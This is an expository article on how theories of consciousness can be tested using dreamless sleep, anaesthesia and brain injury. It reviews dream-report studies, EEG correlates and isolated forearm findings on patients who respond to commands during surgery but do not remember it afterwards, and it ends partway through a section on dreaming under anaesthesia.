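# Theories of consciousness tested on sleep, anaesthesia and other unconscious states

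## Criteria of consciousness and the two ways they can fail

Consciousness, in the sense that most theories try to explain, is subjective experience. A person who tastes coffee, has a headache or dreams of falling is conscious, and a person who has no experience of any kind is unconscious. Theories of consciousness try to explain this difference, usually by pointing to something that the brain does only when there is experience. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) counts 22 or more theories that researchers take seriously.

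Sleep and anaesthesia offer a way to test theories of consciousness. Nobody doubts that a healthy adult who is awake is conscious, and most people suppose that the same adult is sometimes unconscious, perhaps in deep sleep or during surgery. A good theory should give the right answer in both cases. The test applies to any theory, including three families that differ over what the brain must do for consciousness to occur. Recurrent theories hold that a perception becomes conscious when signals in the brain return from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Higher-order theories hold that seeing red is conscious when the person also represents themselves as seeing red. Self-referential theories hold that a conscious state or system must represent itself.

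### Definition, theory, criterion and marker

The differences between a definition, a theory, a criterion and a marker are easy to see in the case of water. A definition identifies the substance the word refers to, for instance as the stuff in rivers and rain. A theory explains how that substance behaves by its molecular structure. We can draw a criterion from the theory, a condition that all water meets and nothing else does, which is that it consists of H₂O. A marker is something an observer can measure, such as a boiling point of 100°C at sea level, that helps to identify water but isn't what makes it water.

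The philosopher Ned Block conceded that he could not define experience except circularly, and thought that one could only point to it, carefully (Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*). He quotes a well-known attempt by John Searle, who meant by consciousness the states of awareness "that begin when one wakes in the morning" and last until dreamless sleep, coma or death. Block objects that this points to too many things at once. It also makes dreamless sleep unconscious by definition, so no experiment could ever find experience in it.

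Bayne and colleagues describe a threat of circularity in testing markers of consciousness. To find out whether a marker works, researchers have to know which people are conscious. They could use a theory to work this out, but they need markers to test the theory. Bayne and colleagues favour starting with cases on which everyone agrees, then using theories and markers to correct each other, and moving only gradually to harder cases. People developed thermometers in this way, first judging them by their own sense of hot and cold and later coming to trust them more than that sense.

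### Necessity, sufficiency and the two errors

A criterion of consciousness is a condition that is meant to be both *necessary*, so that nothing is conscious without meeting it, and *sufficient*, so that everything that meets it is conscious. First-order theories, which include recurrent theories, locate consciousness in representations of the world rather than of one's own mind. Lau and Brown (2019), in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, describe them as holding that the right kind of first-order state is both necessary and sufficient for experience.

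A criterion gives a false negative when a conscious person does not meet its condition, which shows that the condition is not necessary for consciousness. Talking is a poor criterion for this reason, since conscious people are often silent. A false positive occurs when an unconscious person meets the condition, which is therefore not sufficient. A beating heart fails in this way because a brain-dead patient on a ventilator has one. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) also link false negatives to necessity and false positives to sufficiency. They hold that a mechanism that fails in both ways explains nothing and must be rejected.

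One secure counterexample is enough against a criterion, because a criterion is a claim about all cases. A marker can survive some errors, so what matters is how often they occur:

- Sensitivity = conscious people who pass the test ÷ all conscious people tested.
- Specificity = unconscious people who fail the test ÷ all unconscious people tested.

If 60 of 100 conscious patients and 2 of 100 unconscious patients pass a test, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 98%. In a group like this, passing is good evidence of consciousness, but failing is only weak evidence of its absence. Bayne and colleagues add that both figures are specific to the population tested and may be quite different in another.

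These calculations assume that people have been correctly classified as conscious or unconscious, and consciousness is much easier to establish than unconsciousness. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* that nobody can experience having no experience. A dream report is fairly good evidence that the person was conscious, but someone who reports nothing may have been unconscious or may have forgotten. False negatives are therefore easier to establish than false positives, and claims of necessity are easier to refute than claims of sufficiency. A theorist faced with an apparent false positive can always reply that the sleeper was conscious after all.

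Nilsen and colleagues accept that some brain states are unconscious. Their clearest example is brain death with a flat electroencephalogram (EEG), the recording of electrical activity from the scalp. But brain death is a very weak test, because every proposed mechanism of consciousness has stopped and so every theory correctly predicts unconsciousness. A useful test needs a brain that is still quite active while the person experiences nothing.

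### What the word "conscious" applies to

Block's paper is best known for distinguishing two meanings of "consciousness". A state is *phenomenally* conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. It is *access* conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can be access conscious.

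Experience and access to information usually occur together, so Block uses unusual cases to separate them. Patients with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet some of them can guess correctly whether an X or an O is there. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt these guesses himself, until the knowledge just comes to mind. He would have access to the information with no visual experience of it. In the opposite case, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block thinks that she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

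Researchers still dispute the distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, proposed treating access and phenomenal character as two conditions on a single consciousness. Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, replied that experience without access may never occur, but that a redefinition cannot show this. His reply seems right, and it matters for sleep because a sleeper might have experiences that never reach reasoning or report. A definition that requires access would rule this out before anyone had looked. "Conscious" without qualification therefore means phenomenally conscious here.

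The word "conscious" also applies to both creatures and their mental states. For example, a person can be conscious, and so can her pain. One natural way to connect the two uses is to say that a creature is conscious whenever it has at least one conscious state. A theorist who accepts this connection and claims that some feature is sufficient to make a mental state conscious must count a sleeper as conscious if even one state in the sleeping brain has that feature.

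*Theories of consciousness* (Seth and Bayne, 2022) distinguishes between global states and contents. A global state is a person's overall condition, such as wakefulness, dreaming or sedation. A content is a particular experience within that state, such as the smell of coffee.

Anaesthetists have had to make further distinctions for practical reasons. *Unresponsiveness ≠ Unconsciousness* (Sanders, Tononi and colleagues, 2012) separates consciousness from connectedness, which is experience of one's surroundings, and from responsiveness, which is reacting to them. A dreamer is conscious but disconnected. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021) adds that an unconscious person is disconnected too, so disconnection alone does not show whether someone is conscious. Wakefulness is distinct from all three. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state, have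 periods of wakefulness but show no behaviour that suggests awareness.

In 2016 the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued that global states of consciousness differ in several respects at once, so it may not be possible to rank them on a single scale of "levels", with coma near the bottom and alert wakefulness at the top. For example, a vivid dreamer has rich imagery but no awareness of the bedroom, while a drowsy patient under light sedation may have dull experiences but still hear the nurse. It is not obvious which of them is more conscious. Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard disputed the argument, and Bayne, Hohwy and Owen replied in *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard* (2016).

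Researchers still disagree about whether global states of consciousness can be ranked on a single scale. Seth and Bayne treat them as regions in a space of many dimensions. The review *General Anesthesia* (2019) likewise describes states by which elements of consciousness are present rather than by depth. Integrated information theory assigns each system a single quantity, which encourages the idea of one scale. Testing theories on sleep and anaesthesia does not require a ranking, only a distinction between some experience and none.

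### Paradigm cases, and why masked images are not enough

Doerig and colleagues want theories to explain what they call paradigm cases, which are phenomena with a conscious and an unconscious alternative. A theory has to show how a change in its proposed mechanism produces the change from one to the other. The rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own, does not qualify because participants experience owning a hand throughout, and only the object of that experience changes. Comparisons between ordinary wakefulness and the effects of LSD do not qualify either, because people are conscious in both states.

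Visual masking does qualify. The experimenter briefly shows an arrow (the prime), then a larger arrow (the mask), and asks which way the mask points. If the gap between them is short, the viewer does not see the prime but still answers faster when the two arrows point the same way, so the brain has processed the unseen prime. At certain gaps the viewer sees the prime on about half the trials, which lets researchers compare seeing with not seeing while the display stays the same.

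Much of the evidence about consciousness comes from experiments of this general kind, but the viewer is awake on every trial. Whatever wakefulness contributes is present whether or not the arrow is visible, so the comparison cannot reveal it. A process that separates seen from unseen arrows in waking people might not be enough for consciousness without that contribution. It might continue in an unconscious sleeper, which would be a false positive. It might also be absent in a dreamer, who sees things without an external stimulus, and this would be a false negative.

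Doerig and colleagues accept that contents and global states may need different mechanisms, though they would prefer one principle for all the paradigm cases. They compare a theory that covers only one phenomenon to a six-neuron model of binocular rivalry, the alternation that occurs when each eye receives a different image. That model explains rivalry and leaves consciousness in general untouched. (They also ask what a theory implies about very small networks, which is a separate test.)

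Theorists have concentrated on the contents of consciousness. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from proponents of five theories about what each theory has to explain. The entry for integrated information theory includes the loss of consciousness in deep sleep, when neurons remain active. The entries for recurrent and higher-order theories list topics such as perceptual organisation and the relation between experience and performance, although the recurrent entry also cites the effects of anaesthesia as evidence. Seth and Bayne remark that higher-order theorists rarely discuss global states, and suggest that these theorists could naturally appeal to a breakdown of the brain's capacity to represent its own states.

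A theorist can also add background conditions. Victor Lamme, the leading proponent of recurrent processing, holds that local recurrence in the perceptual areas is sufficient for consciousness if other enabling factors, such as arousal from the brainstem, are present. This may well be true, but if a sleeper had recurrence without arousal, the lack of arousal would explain why she was unconscious. Recurrence would then explain only which contents a suitably aroused brain experiences.

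A more awkward problem is that the paradigm cases may not always be unconscious. Doerig and colleagues list non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements) and anaesthesia as unconscious states, but Nilsen and colleagues argue that this cannot be assumed, because people woken from either condition quite often report dreams. If they are right, the demand for an unconscious alternative still stands, but "asleep" or "anaesthetised" is too coarse a description of one.

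### An example: obeying commands

Doctors often ask a patient to squeeze a hand or open the eyes. Treating "obeys commands" as a criterion of consciousness shows how the errors arise, although nobody thinks that consciousness is the same thing as obedience.

| Person | Any experience? | Obeys? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and able to move | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Dreaming | Yes, disconnected | No | False negative |
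| In deep sleep, reports nothing on waking | Uncertain | No | Correct if there was no experience; false negative if the sleeper forgot it |
| Anaesthetised | Varies between patients | Usually no | Correct if there is no experience; false negative for a dreaming patient, or one who is aware and cannot move |
| Awake but fully paralysed | Yes | No | False negative |

The false negatives have different causes. According to the review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026), a response to command requires perception of the command, enough arousal, the selection of an action and a working motor pathway. The dreamer typically fails at the first step, because she does not experience the words as a command. The paralysed patient hears the command, understands it and tries to respond, and fails only because his motor pathway does not work.

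Surgery can unintentionally leave a patient conscious but paralysed, because anaesthetists often give muscle relaxants as well as anaesthetics. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* (2021) cites the rare patients who are aware during an operation but are thought to be unconscious because they don't move. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist keeps the muscle relaxant out of one arm so the patient can still move that hand. The review *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026) gives pooled figures from 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded to a command at some point while anaesthesia was beginning or under way. In an ordinary operation, these patients would have looked unconscious. The figure does not show whether the other patients were conscious.

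The table shows no false positives, so following commands might still be sufficient for consciousness in human beings. The best candidate counterexamples are epileptic absence seizures, during which some people follow simple, well-practised commands such as clenching a fist. Bayne and colleagues answer that it is unclear whether these people are fully unconscious. This reply is reasonable here, and expected given how hard it is to prove that consciousness is absent. They would not treat following commands as sufficient in artificial intelligence, because a system might do so without being conscious.

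Brain recordings can remove the test's reliance on movement. A researcher can ask a motionless patient to imagine playing tennis and look for the pattern of brain activity that healthy people show when they do so. This could identify a paralysed patient who is awake, but it doesn't help with dreamers, who would still have to take in the instruction. Brain-based measures can also be wrong. Nilsen and colleagues cite work in which some of them failed to detect that people were able to respond, even when those people had received a muscle relaxant and no anaesthetic.

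A person in deep sleep is harder to assess than any of these patients. She does not follow commands and remembers nothing, and even a better command test would not show whether she had an experience and forgot it.

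## How much of dreamless sleep is unconscious

Most people assume that a sleeper who isn't dreaming has no experience at all. The philosopher Evan Thompson calls this the default view in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* (2015). The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, once used this assumption to explain what consciousness is, writing that "it is what vanishes every night when we fall into a dreamless sleep".

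If the default view is right, every healthy person is an ideal test case each night, because they are unconscious while their brain is still active. If it is wrong, a theory that classifies some dreamless sleepers as conscious may be correct, and researchers would mistake that result for a false positive.

The evidence for the default view comes largely from what people say when a researcher wakes them. Thompson explains that people who wake from deep sleep tend to report only a short fragment of what was going through their minds, or nothing. Scientists conclude that these sleepers were aware of little or nothing.

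Researchers divide sleep into stages using the EEG, eye movements and muscle tone. Non-REM (NREM) sleep has three stages: N1 is the transition into sleep, N2 is light sleep and takes up about half the night, and N3 is deep sleep, when large slow waves dominate the EEG. In REM sleep the EEG looks more like that of a waking person, and the muscles go slack. People have experiences in every stage, although researchers in the 1950s thought that dreams occurred almost entirely in REM sleep, as the review *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (2025) recounts. How often people report these experiences depends partly on the question. Someone who was thinking about tomorrow's shopping while asleep may say they weren't dreaming, but still say yes if asked whether they experienced anything.

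### Waking people and asking them

To find out how often sleepers have experiences, researchers wake the same person many times in a night. Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, did this with seven healthy people over 44 nights. The participants first practised with the questionnaire at home for two weeks. In the laboratory they wore a net of 256 electrodes, and a computer played a 1.5-second sound every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever stage of sleep they were in. The participants signalled that they had heard it and stayed on their backs with their eyes closed. An experimenter then asked over an intercom, "What was the last thing going through your mind prior to the alarm sound?"

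Any thought, image, perception or emotion counted. Asking only about the last moment keeps the demand on memory small, and it lets researchers match each answer to the brain activity just before the alarm. They sorted the answers into three types:

- Experience with content: the sleeper can describe at least some of it, such as eating bacon (a real report from N3).
- Experience without recall of content, often called a *white dream*: the sleeper is sure that she was experiencing something but cannot say what.
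- No experience: the sleeper recalls nothing and has no impression that anything was going on.

Participants gave 741 answers, including a few when they were already awake. They described an experience in 45% of the answers, reported a white dream (an experience whose content they couldn't recall) in 33% and reported no experience in 22%. On average, the seven participants recalled content 23% of the time from N3, 42% from N2 and 82% from REM sleep.

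Counting everything except recalled content as unconsciousness misreads these figures. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* (2018) gives the rate of unconsciousness as 58% in N2 and 77% in N3. These rates equal 100% minus the 2013 rates of recalled content, so they appear to include white dreams. If white dreams are experiences, as the people who report them believe, the true rates are a good deal lower.

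The largest collection of such awakenings is the DREAM database, which Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) describe in *A dream EEG and mentation database*. It pools 20 datasets from different laboratories, with 505 participants and 2,643 awakenings, and sorts the reports into the same three types. Its comparison of sleep stages uses 1,550 awakenings:

| Stage | Awakenings | Experience with content | White dream | No experience |
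|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 110 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| N2 | 861 | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| N3 | 64 | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| REM | 515 | 81% | 2% | 17% |

People woken from N2 sleep report an experience nearly two-thirds of the time, and those woken from N3 do so more than half the time, so neither stage can be assumed to be unconscious. About one in six awakenings from REM sleep yields a report of no experience, so REM sleep can't be assumed to be conscious either. The N3 row is based on only 64 awakenings, and its rate of recalled content is about twice what Siclari and colleagues found in 2013.

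White dreams are much rarer in the database than in the 2013 study. Laboratories differ in how they question people, and some record only whether a sleeper recalled a dream. A hesitant "nothing, I think" might be recorded as a white dream in one laboratory and as no experience in another. The proportion of sleep that looks unconscious therefore depends partly on how laboratories question sleepers and record their answers.

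### Brain activity before the alarm

Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017), in *The neural correlates of dreaming*, asked whether brain activity differs before different kinds of report. They compared awakenings from the same type of sleep, which removes many of the differences between a sleeping and a waking brain. They looked mainly at slow waves (1 to 4 cycles per second) in the 20 seconds before the alarm. Slow waves occur when large groups of neurons repeatedly fall silent and start firing again. Siclari and colleagues think these silences disrupt the interactions between brain areas that experience depends on.

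The first experiment used 233 awakenings of 32 people. In N2 sleep, slow waves in a region at the back of the brain were weaker before people reported an experience than before they reported none. A second experiment, with seven trained participants and 815 awakenings, confirmed the result in NREM sleep. Combined data from ten people showed a similar difference in REM sleep, in much the same place. The researchers call this region the posterior hot zone.

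In the third experiment, they tried to predict the reports. Seven new participants slept while a computer monitored electrodes over the hot zone and woke them when the activity passed a threshold. After the researchers removed recordings with artefacts, 33 of 36 predictions of experience and 21 of 26 predictions of no experience were right, or 87% overall. This is impressive, but the computer only woke people when the signal was fairly extreme, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work at an arbitrary moment.

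Slow waves in the hot zone were weaker before white dreams than before reports of no experience, as they were before dreams with content. Fast activity, above 20 cycles per second, did not differ detectably between white dreams and no experience, but frontal and parietal areas showed more of it before dreams with content than before white dreams. Siclari and colleagues infer that weak posterior slow waves accompany having an experience and that some of the frontal activity accompanies remembering its content.

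The 32 people in the study's first experiment came from a pool of 69. To qualify, they had to give at least one report of experience and one of no experience from NREM sleep in the same night. This allowed comparisons within the same person, but it excluded people who always gave the same answer. The researchers also knew which report went with which recording when they analysed the data.

Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020) removed this last problem in *The Dream Catcher experiment*. Their analysts had to tell from sleep recordings, without seeing the reports, whether someone had been dreaming, and they found no marker of dreaming in the strength of the EEG's frequency bands. The commentary *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* (2020) cites this result among a series of inconsistent ones, some of which partly replicate the 2017 findings. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity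 varies with sleep stage* (2023) tested a different measure, the complexity of the signal over the back of the head, which is roughly how hard the signal is to compress. This measure did not distinguish dreams from no experience in 99 awakenings from N2.

Wong and colleagues also trained classifiers on the pooled recordings in the DREAM database. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best average scores were 0.586 for NREM sleep and 0.700 for REM sleep. They used only three electrodes per person, so we would expect weak scores if the difference is confined to one region. Still, no laboratory can yet tell with confidence from an arbitrary recording whether a sleeper was having an experience. The 2017 result is good evidence that "experience" and "no experience" reports often follow different brain states, but it does not give researchers a test they could use to overrule a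 report.

### Experience without a dream

Windt, Nielsen and Thompson (2016), in *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?*, point out that "dreamless sleep" is only as clear as the word "dream". They define a dream as an immersive hallucination, in which the sleeper seems to be present in a world, at some place and time. Someone could fall short of this and still be conscious, and they distinguish three main ways:

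- Isolated images and thoughts. A sleeper may see a single static picture, feel a movement or turn over an idea, without any surrounding scene. This is common at sleep onset and in NREM sleep.
- Perceptions and bodily sensations. The experience comes mainly from a real stimulus, such as a noise or a pain. If a real pain occurs within a hallucinated scene, there may be no fact about whether it is a dream.
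- Experience without content. There are no images, thoughts or sense of being a particular person, but perhaps a bare feeling of being alive or of time passing.

The first kind is well supported. The tables above already include it as experience, because the researchers asked about thoughts as well as scenes. Much sleep that is dreamless in Windt and colleagues' sense is therefore conscious, according to the sleepers' reports.

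Sleepwalking gives some support to the second kind. Windt and colleagues suggest that people who drive while sleepwalking may still perceive something of their surroundings. Other episodes involve dreams. One patient who stood up in bed during N3 and raised his arm said afterwards that he was holding up a collapsing roof. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, interviewed people straight after similar episodes. The sleepers recalled an experience and its content after 56% of episodes, an experience but not its content after 25%, and nothing after 19%. Reports of experience followed activation in posterior brain areas, much as in ordinary dreaming.

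The third kind is the most controversial and matters most for the default view. If there can be experience without content, a sleeper might truthfully report on waking that nothing had been going through her mind, and still have been conscious. Windt and colleagues suggest that some white dreams may be accurate reports of such experiences rather than dreams whose content was forgotten. They do not claim that experience continues all night, and they treat whether unconscious sleep exists as an open empirical question.

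### Remembering that one slept well

Philosophers in India argued about contentless experience in sleep long before there were sleep laboratories. Thompson traces one argument to a commentary on the *Yoga Sūtras* from the third or fourth century CE, which the Advaita Vedānta school later defended. It runs as follows:

1. A person who wakes from dreamless sleep can say, "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything."
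2. She knows this from memory and does not have to work it out from how rested she feels.
3. A memory depends on a trace left by an earlier experience.
4. So she had some experience, of peace and of not knowing anything, while she slept without dreaming.

The rival Nyāya school rejected the second step. Its philosophers thought that the waking person quickly and silently infers that she knew nothing, because she was asleep, her senses and mental faculties had shut down, and she remembers nothing. The Advaitins replied that failing to remember something does not prove that one was unconscious of it, and that the feeling of having been asleep and unknowing is better explained as a memory.

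A modern objection is that people are poor judges of their own sleep. Patients with insomnia often say they were awake when recordings show they were asleep, and they underestimate how long they slept. Thompson answers that the argument does not require memories of dreamless sleep to be generally reliable, because a single accurate one would show that experience is possible in that state.

This is correct, but somebody still has to show that one such memory exists, and the Nyāya account explains the same feeling without it. A person who wakes up refreshed and sees daylight has enough evidence for an inference, which could be so fast that it feels like remembering. Broader doctrines also influenced each side. As the review *Consciousness Without Content* (2020) explains, Nyāya does not allow cognitive states without an object, while Advaita holds that pure consciousness is always present.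 The argument makes contentless sleep experience a serious possibility, but introspection on an ordinary morning can't settle whether it occurs.

### Reports of awareness without content

Some experienced meditators describe "witnessing" their sleep, meaning that they are aware of being asleep but have no thoughts or images. Windt and colleagues cite recordings in which such meditators show more fast brain activity than other people during NREM sleep. This fits their reports, but years of meditation might change the sleeping brain in ways that have nothing to do with experience. In *Nothingness Is All There Is*, Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues (2022) studied awareness without an object during sleep using microphenomenology, which involves detailed interviews about what an experience was like. Such interviews can produce careful descriptions, but they cannot show which stage of sleep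 an experience came from or rule out that it occurred while the person was briefly awake.

In a larger study, *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,024 awakenings from N2 in 44 healthy adults who were good sleepers. The participants reported experiences with content after 432 awakenings, white dreams after 364 and no experience after 228. In most earlier studies, a report of no experience would have ended the questioning, but Michalak and colleagues then asked whether the person had felt a sense of presence before waking, meaning a feeling of being alive, or of the present moment or time passing.

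On average, participants said yes in about half of these cases. If they were right, the usual "no experience" category mixes minimal experience with unconsciousness, and only about one N2 awakening in nine followed complete unconsciousness. This would distort any test of a theory. If researchers labelled awakenings with the first question alone, even a perfect criterion of consciousness would classify about half of the "unconscious" sleepers as conscious, and would seem to have a false positive rate of about 50%.

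The figure may be unreliable because the follow-up question names the experience it asks about. The experimenters had also read participants a manual explaining the questions, and participants had practised at home for a week. A person who has just woken certainly has a sense of presence, and she might mistakenly attribute it to the few seconds before she woke. The proportion also varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. This variation could reflect real differences in sleep or different interpretations of an unfamiliar question.

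The answers do not look like guesses, however. People who reported a sense of presence rated their preceding sleep as the shallowest of any group, while those who denied it rated their sleep as deep and felt the sleepiest. That would fit with the first group having been closer to waking. But the ratings come from the same drowsy people as the reports, and Michalak and colleagues leave the brain activity behind the two states for later work. Their study makes it unsafe to treat "nothing was going through my mind" as a report of unconsciousness, but it is weaker evidence that half of the sleepers who say this were conscious.

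### The memory objection

Besides experience without content, a "no experience" report could hide an experience that the sleeper has completely forgotten. The objection has three premises.

The first is that researchers classify a stretch of sleep as unconscious because the person reports no experience on waking, as they plainly did in the studies above. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in the DREAM database paper that people who report no experience may have been unconscious or may just not remember it.

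The second premise is that a person can report a past experience only if she still remembers it. The serial-awakening method shortens the gap between the experience and the report to a few seconds but cannot remove it, because she has to wake up before she can answer.

According to the third premise, sleep or waking up can destroy the memory of an experience, or prevent it from forming, so thoroughly that no impression remains. If reports of white dreams are accurate, they show that people forget the content of experiences in sleep. A result from the 2013 study by Siclari and colleagues is also suggestive. In two of the seven participants, reports of no experience from N2 and N3 rose from 0% on the first night of a session to 30% on later nights, when broken sleep had made them more tired. They may have become unconscious more often, or they may equally have had as many experiences as before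 and been too groggy to retain them.

A report of no experience therefore does not prove that the sleeper had none. But the objection provides no evidence that sleepers are always conscious, or even that they usually are when they report nothing.

Sleepers notice some of their forgetting, since they sometimes report white dreams and sometimes report nothing. One reply takes this to show that they can tell forgetting from having had no experience, but someone who had lost every trace of an experience would have nothing to notice. Michalak and colleagues found that about 70% of white dreams came without any impression of having forgotten something rich. If faint experiences often leave only a bare impression, even fainter ones may leave none.

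A better reply to the memory objection uses evidence from brain activity. If reports of no experience were cases of more complete forgetting, we might expect the activity before them to resemble the activity before white dreams. Siclari and colleagues instead found stronger posterior slow waves before reports of no experience than before white dreams, and they take this as evidence that the hot zone tracks experience and not recall. The result makes it less likely that forgetting explains every case, but it isn't decisive. Strong slow waves might also prevent lasting memories from forming, and so precede total forgetting as well as unconsciousness. Ruling this out requires an independent reason to think that slow waves abolish experience, which is close to what the test was supposed to establish.

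A final reply is that the objection proves too much, because if we can never rule out forgotten experience, we could not call any state unconscious. I think this is a good answer to someone who argues only that forgetting is possible. It does not answer someone who has evidence that sleepers in particular forget a great deal, so the objection is stronger for sleep than for brain death.

### Three meanings of "dreamless sleep"

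"Dreamless sleep" can mean sleep without an immersive dream. Researchers can identify such sleep fairly well by asking people what they experienced, but they can't use it as an example of unconsciousness, because the sleeper may have been thinking or feeling pain. It is more useful for finding false negatives, since a person who wakes from N3 and reports a single thought was very probably conscious.

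"Dreamless sleep" can also mean sleep from which a person wakes with no experience to report. Laboratory studies record these reports, which allow a statistical test of a criterion for consciousness. It would count against the criterion if sleepers met it just as often before reports of no experience as before reports of dreams, in the same people and the same stage of sleep. Forgetting and minimal awareness would then have to account for nearly all the apparent false positives. The test is stronger if the sleepers also deny any sense of presence. A single awakening proves little, because the sleeper may have forgotten an experience.

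In the strictest sense, dreamless sleep is sleep without experience. A single sleeper known to be in this state who met a criterion for consciousness would refute that criterion. Such sleep may well be common, but no report or recording can yet identify an instance of it with certainty. For now, studies of natural sleep can therefore show only that, if the sleepers who met a criterion were unconscious, the criterion gave false positives.

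## Which anaesthetised and brain-injured people are unconscious

An anaesthetist can raise the dose until a patient stops reacting, and many studies of consciousness compare people's brains before and after that point. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* criticises this method because it defines unconsciousness by behaviour. Anaesthesia may therefore fail, as natural sleep does, to provide a person who is certainly unconscious while the brain is still active.

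A motionless patient under anaesthesia could be in any of four situations:

| Situation | Could she follow a command? | What she says afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | No | Nothing |
| Disconnected experience, such as a dream | No | Describes a dream, or nothing if she has forgotten it |
| Connected experience, later remembered | Often, if she can move | Describes part of the operation |
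| Connected experience, later forgotten | Often, if she can move | Nothing |

A paralysed patient who lies still and later reports nothing could belong in any row except the one for remembered experience. To narrow down which row applies, researchers have to test patients during anaesthesia as well as question them afterwards.

### Commands under anaesthesia

The isolated forearm technique tests for connected experience while it is happening. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm before injecting a muscle relaxant, which keeps the drug out of that forearm. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze their hand. According to *General Anesthesia*, the cuff is unnecessary if the patient has had no muscle relaxant.

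Earlier studies suggested that as many as 37% of patients might respond after a painful stimulus. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports a test of this in routine practice, with 260 adults at six sites. The researchers gave the command after the anaesthetist had pushed a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe (intubation). Twelve patients (4.6%) responded, and five of them squeezed again to signal pain.

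The responders were 39 years old on average and the other patients 51, which suggested that young people might be at greater risk. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022) tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40. They gave the commands before surgery started, in ten hospitals across six countries, according to The New Daily's *One out of ten patients respond to commands under general anaesthetic* (2022). Thirty-seven patients (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. Half of the responders indicated that they were in pain (University of Sydney, 2022). Responses were less common in patients who received anaesthetic continuously between the initial dose and intubation, so the initial dose may have been wearing off in some of those who did not.

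A hand can also close by reflex, so Lennertz and colleagues compared responses to the command with responses to a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, and four only to the nonsense statement. If the words had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. This is only modest evidence that the patients as a group understood the command, and a few of the 37 may have moved without understanding anything. A second squeeze to signal pain is harder to explain as a reflex.

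The technique can also miss conscious patients, who may hear the words but be too drowsy or confused to act on them. The 2017 study describes its figure as conservative.

Monitors that estimate the depth of anaesthesia do not reliably distinguish patients who respond from those who do not. In the 2017 study, the average reading before intubation was 54 for responders and 42 for everyone else. But readings varied widely in both groups, with a standard deviation of 20 points among responders, so the readings of many responders must have been similar to those of non-responders.

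### Awareness that patients forget

None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery in the 2017 study remembered anything from the operation. The responders in the 2022 study did not remember the commands either, although one person reported a clear memory of the surgery itself, as The Medical Republic's *But hey, it's ok if they don't remember it, right?* notes.

Studies that rely on memory therefore find much lower rates of awareness. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed a century of research on what people report after an anaesthetic. In the three largest clinical studies, with nearly 38,000 participants in total, 0.1% to 0.4% of patients remembered being aware. The share of patients who responded to commands in the two forearm studies was roughly ten to a hundred times as high.

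Much of the gap probably comes from the drugs' effect on memory. Lindsay, Adapa and colleagues (2025) scanned 25 volunteers sedated with propofol, a common anaesthetic, to study its effect on the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories of events. Their paper, *The amnesic effects of propofol on functional connectivity in the hippocampus*, describes blocking new memories as one of the main actions of general anaesthetics, alongside unconsciousness. If a dose blocks new memories but not experience, a patient can follow a command and not remember it an hour later.

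The two kinds of study also test different people at different times. The forearm studies tested patients just after a strong stimulus, and Lennertz and colleagues included only young adults. These differences may account for part of the gap, but they cannot explain why nobody in the 2017 study remembered responding.

The memory objection is much stronger for anaesthesia than for sleep, because patients in the forearm studies followed commands that they could not remember later. A lack of memory is therefore very weak evidence that an anaesthetised patient was unconscious.

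### Dreams under anaesthesia

The forearm technique can't detect dreams, so researchers have to ask about them afterwards. The review by Sikka and colleagues covers 157 studies with 87,866 participants. The proportion of people who remembered dreaming varied greatly, even with the same drug:

| Drug | Patients in clinical studies | Volunteers in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 0–95% | 44–100% |
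| Propofol | 0–64% | 0–77% |
| Dexmedetomidine, a sedative with sleep-like effects | 3–41% | 36–93% |
| Inhaled anaesthetics such as sevoflurane | 0–60%, mostly 3–8% | 11–60% (sevoflurane) |
| Xenon | No figure | 0–70% |

These ranges are too wide to give any drug a single meaningful rate. The studies differed in dose, in what other drugs people received and in when they were interviewed. Only 13 of the 141 clinical studies defined dreaming.

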